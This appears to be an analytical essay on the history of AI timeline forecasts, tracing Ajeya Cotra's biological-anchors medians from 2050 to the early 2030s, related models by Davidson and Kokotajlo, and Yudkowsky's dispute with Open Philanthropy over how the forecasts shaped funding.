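Cotra's most important reason for shortening her timelines was that she now thought a less capable model could be transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would have nearly the same effect. Suppose people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If they first built AI developers that made the field ten times faster, they would need only one more year. A model that automates a single field can probably also be smaller than one that automates all of them.

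The lower bar also weakened Cotra's case for long horizons, which rested on the need for models to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that such learning had become easier to train, but she now thought that models could greatly accelerate AI research without it, by writing code of a kind they had seen in training.

Her new anchor is based on a language model of roughly brain size, trained with a horizon of about one second. The middle of her short-horizon band was 32 seconds, so the new anchor requires one and a half orders of magnitude less compute, which equals about four years of growth at her later pace. The price correction accounts for another two and a half years.

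Shulman contributed to three of Cotra's four most important reasons for shortening her timelines, and Kokotajlo to one. She didn't credit Yudkowsky with any of them. She also rejected some claims that she associated with short timelines, including the idea that AI would suddenly become much more general when researchers stumbled on "a deep core of intelligence".

Cotra still relied on the biological figures in 2022, as her response to DeepMind's Chinchilla results shows. Those results implied that training data should grow in proportion to a network's size, rather than to its size raised to the power of 0.8. Starting from GPT-3's size and data, a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 4.4 times as much data under the new rule as under the old one, which delays the forecast date by less than two years.

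One reader objected that a better recipe for training should never delay TAI, since developers could always keep using the old one. Another answered that the effect depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If she fixes a level of performance, the better recipe brings the date forward. Cotra had instead used the brain to fix the size of the network, so the better recipe required more data and pushed the date back. The first reader thought this put far too much trust in the anchor.

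Cotra immediately conceded one point to readers. They noticed that she had given TAI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, only a 5% chance in the next four years, and then a 20% chance in the six after that. She agreed that 2026 looked a little early for the 10% mark and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028, though she warned that such intuitions change from day to day.

She also described pressures that she had not included in her list of reasons. A large revision might make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her an incentive to revise her forecast slowly. But most of her social circle expected TAI soon, and for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late, and very rarely that they were too early.

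### Her later dates

Cotra's medians kept moving earlier, although she gave them for different events:

| When she gave it | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | TAI | 2050 |
| August 2022 | TAI | About 2040 |
| November 2023 | AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs | About 2036 |
| Some time later | AI equivalent to roughly ten times the research labour | 2031 or 2032 |

The 2023 figure comes from *AI Timelines*, a dialogue in which Cotra's median was 13 years away, Kokotajlo's 4 and Erdil's 40. Looking back on it, Cotra wrote that her timelines had become "substantially shorter" and now resembled those of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Her main reason was that AI performance on tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. The improvement also seemed to carry over to real work after only a moderate delay.

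She had also begun to defer to engineers at Redwood Research and METR. She said they understood the arguments as well as she did and had much more experience with the best systems, which she still didn't use regularly in her own work. In another comment, she said people seemed to be getting a productivity boost of 5% to 30% from AI, so she found it somewhat aggressive to expect a tenfold boost within a couple of years.

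Cotra's 2020 model gave only a 9% to 11% chance that training TAI would be affordable by 2031 or 2032, the years that later became her median for an easier event. Comparing the two therefore exaggerates how much her forecast changed. One participant in the discussion thought TAI would come about two years after his own median for the easier event.

By 2026 Cotra was working at METR. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that the predictions about software engineering she had made on 14 January for the end of that year already seemed "much too conservative". The reasons she has given since 2023 for changing her views are new results and the judgement of people who work with the systems, not objections to the anchors.

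### Karnofsky's median

Karnofsky's view is harder to trace. He gave a median of about 2060 in 2021 and repeated it in his reply to Yudkowsky, so the critique did not change his view at the time. In a December 2025 discussion, he said his November 2021 essay on bounding was probably the best public account of what he believed then and had believed for several years. This is evidence that his view was stable up to 2021, but it doesn't show whether his median changed afterwards, and there is no later public figure to compare with Cotra's.

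### What later models kept

Cotra projected algorithms, hardware and spending as fixed trends. Davidson's 2023 model kept her framework but added a feedback loop, making progress depend on how much research people and AI systems do. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

An engineer who worked on the feedback-loop model recalled that Davidson had its basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, and then spent a year adding features, collecting comments and testing it. Davidson published the model about two months after ChatGPT's release. His work, which built on Cotra's model, had already helped change her forecast in her 2022 update.

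Kokotajlo, a lead author of *AI 2027*, also built on the model. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says he had been looking at Cotra's work when he predicted revenue for an earlier scenario, written in 2021. He once compared her framework to a climate model and argued that everyone should base their timelines on some variation of the framework. He wrote that a forecaster who thinks data is the real obstacle could still use it by raising the requirement and projecting how fast people will gather data.

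Yudkowsky was unimpressed that Kokotajlo could get 2030 from a model that gave Cotra 2050. He asked why, if the model can produce both dates equally well, people don't admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo replied that he thought the model had influenced his intuitions more than they had influenced it, and that they had shifted as he played with it. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and said that his own still played a central role. Another participant thought Kokotajlo's later models obviously didn't build on Cotra's at all.

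Kokotajlo's account holds up for the model's structure but not for its biology. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), his group, the AI Futures Project, explains that its original model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The model keeps effective compute as its scale but no longer uses the brain to set the target. It therefore drops the part Yudkowsky attacked most but keeps a way of forecasting that he also rejects.

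### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, particularly at Oxford, of letting badly reasoned forecasts control funding and of promoting them over sounder beliefs. His main examples were Cotra's 30-year median and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the two reports represented the foundation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to follow from it. In the discussion, he added that his 2021 critique had "roughly zero impact" on the foundation, as he had predicted.

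He asked insiders to correct him but set a demanding test. He wanted evidence from before ChatGPT that people who expected AGI within 30 years, or thought ruin more than 10% likely, had controlled substantial funding, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. Showing that staff had held or discussed other views was not enough.

Documents from the time show that the foundation was not publicly committed to 2050. Cotra's report carried a notice that it did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Karnofsky had claimed in 2016 that TAI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Cotra's update, with a median 18 years away, came out almost four months before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky had already dismissed statements like Karnofsky's, comparing them to an expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers that it has a 10% chance of going down as early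 as next week.

Cotra's update also contains the best written evidence about funding. She wrote that forecasting an earlier arrival of transformative AI was, in theory, a reason to shift money towards AI risk from areas such as biological risk. It made no difference in practice, because the foundation had already wanted to spend more on AI risk and mainly lacked the capacity to find and assess grants. The earlier median of 2050 had therefore probably not been limiting the foundation's spending on AI risk.

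The forecast could still have influenced which projects got money, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about MIRI. In 2022 Astral Codex Ten expected the report to affect millions of dollars in funding, but that was an outsider's prediction. The evidence about actual grants consists mostly of recollections. One respondent, who wrote as though familiar with the staff, said that many of them had medians under 30 years and put the risk above 10%, and that they focused on early-arrival scenarios because they thought they could do more about those. The respondent thought most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at such scenarios. If accurate, this would meet Yudkowsky's test, but the respondent was unsure how to measure it. A list of grants with the reasons for each would be better evidence.

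Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with the foundation. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. This memory supports both sides, because people near the foundation expected AI early but kept that view from the public.

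The strongest reply about Oxford rests on records from 2017, although the person who held them released the figures only in 2025. That person had asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw probability curves for when AGI would arrive, without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so five of the eight fell within 17 years. This contradicts Yudkowsky's description of Oxford, but the institute did not decide Open Philanthropy's grants.

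Whether Cotra's report replaced sounder beliefs depends on what its readers believed before. One respondent recalled that many people in the movement had expected AI even later, so the report moved them in the right direction. Another cited a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters predicted that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. Her report gave readers who shared the superforecasters' expectations a reason to expect TAI sooner, but gave those who already agreed with Yudkowsky a reason to expect it later.

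Yudkowsky also said that Open Philanthropy's essay contest had given all its prize money to arguments for later dates or lower risk. But the contest took place in 2023, after his own cut-off. His complaint about publicity is still more persuasive than his claim about what staff believed, because before August 2022 Cotra's 2050 median was far more prominent than the shorter estimates people around the foundation held in private.

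### How much credit the critics can claim

New AI systems gave nearly everyone a reason to expect TAI sooner, so Cotra might well have shortened her timelines without any critics. Suppose she had an 80% chance of moving her median ten years earlier if a particular critic influenced her, and a 60% chance if he didn't. If we started with even odds that he had influenced her, seeing the change should raise that probability only to 57%.

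The details of Cotra's 2022 revision suggest that Yudkowsky had not persuaded her. He had argued that the anchors give no information about timing and that the honest answer was "I don't know". Had she agreed, she should have stopped using the brain to set the size of the network, and probably spread her forecast over more years. She did neither, and the period over which her probability rose from 10% to 60% shrank from about 32 years to about 24. Her later reliance on measured performance is closer to what he wanted, but she attributes it to new results.

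The case that Shulman, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Davidson influenced Cotra is much better, because she thanked each of them for help with a particular reason on her list. They had argued about how to use her framework rather than whether to use it. The list doesn't settle the matter completely, because she knew that two years of hearing from people, including Yudkowsky, that her dates were too late might have affected her judgement.
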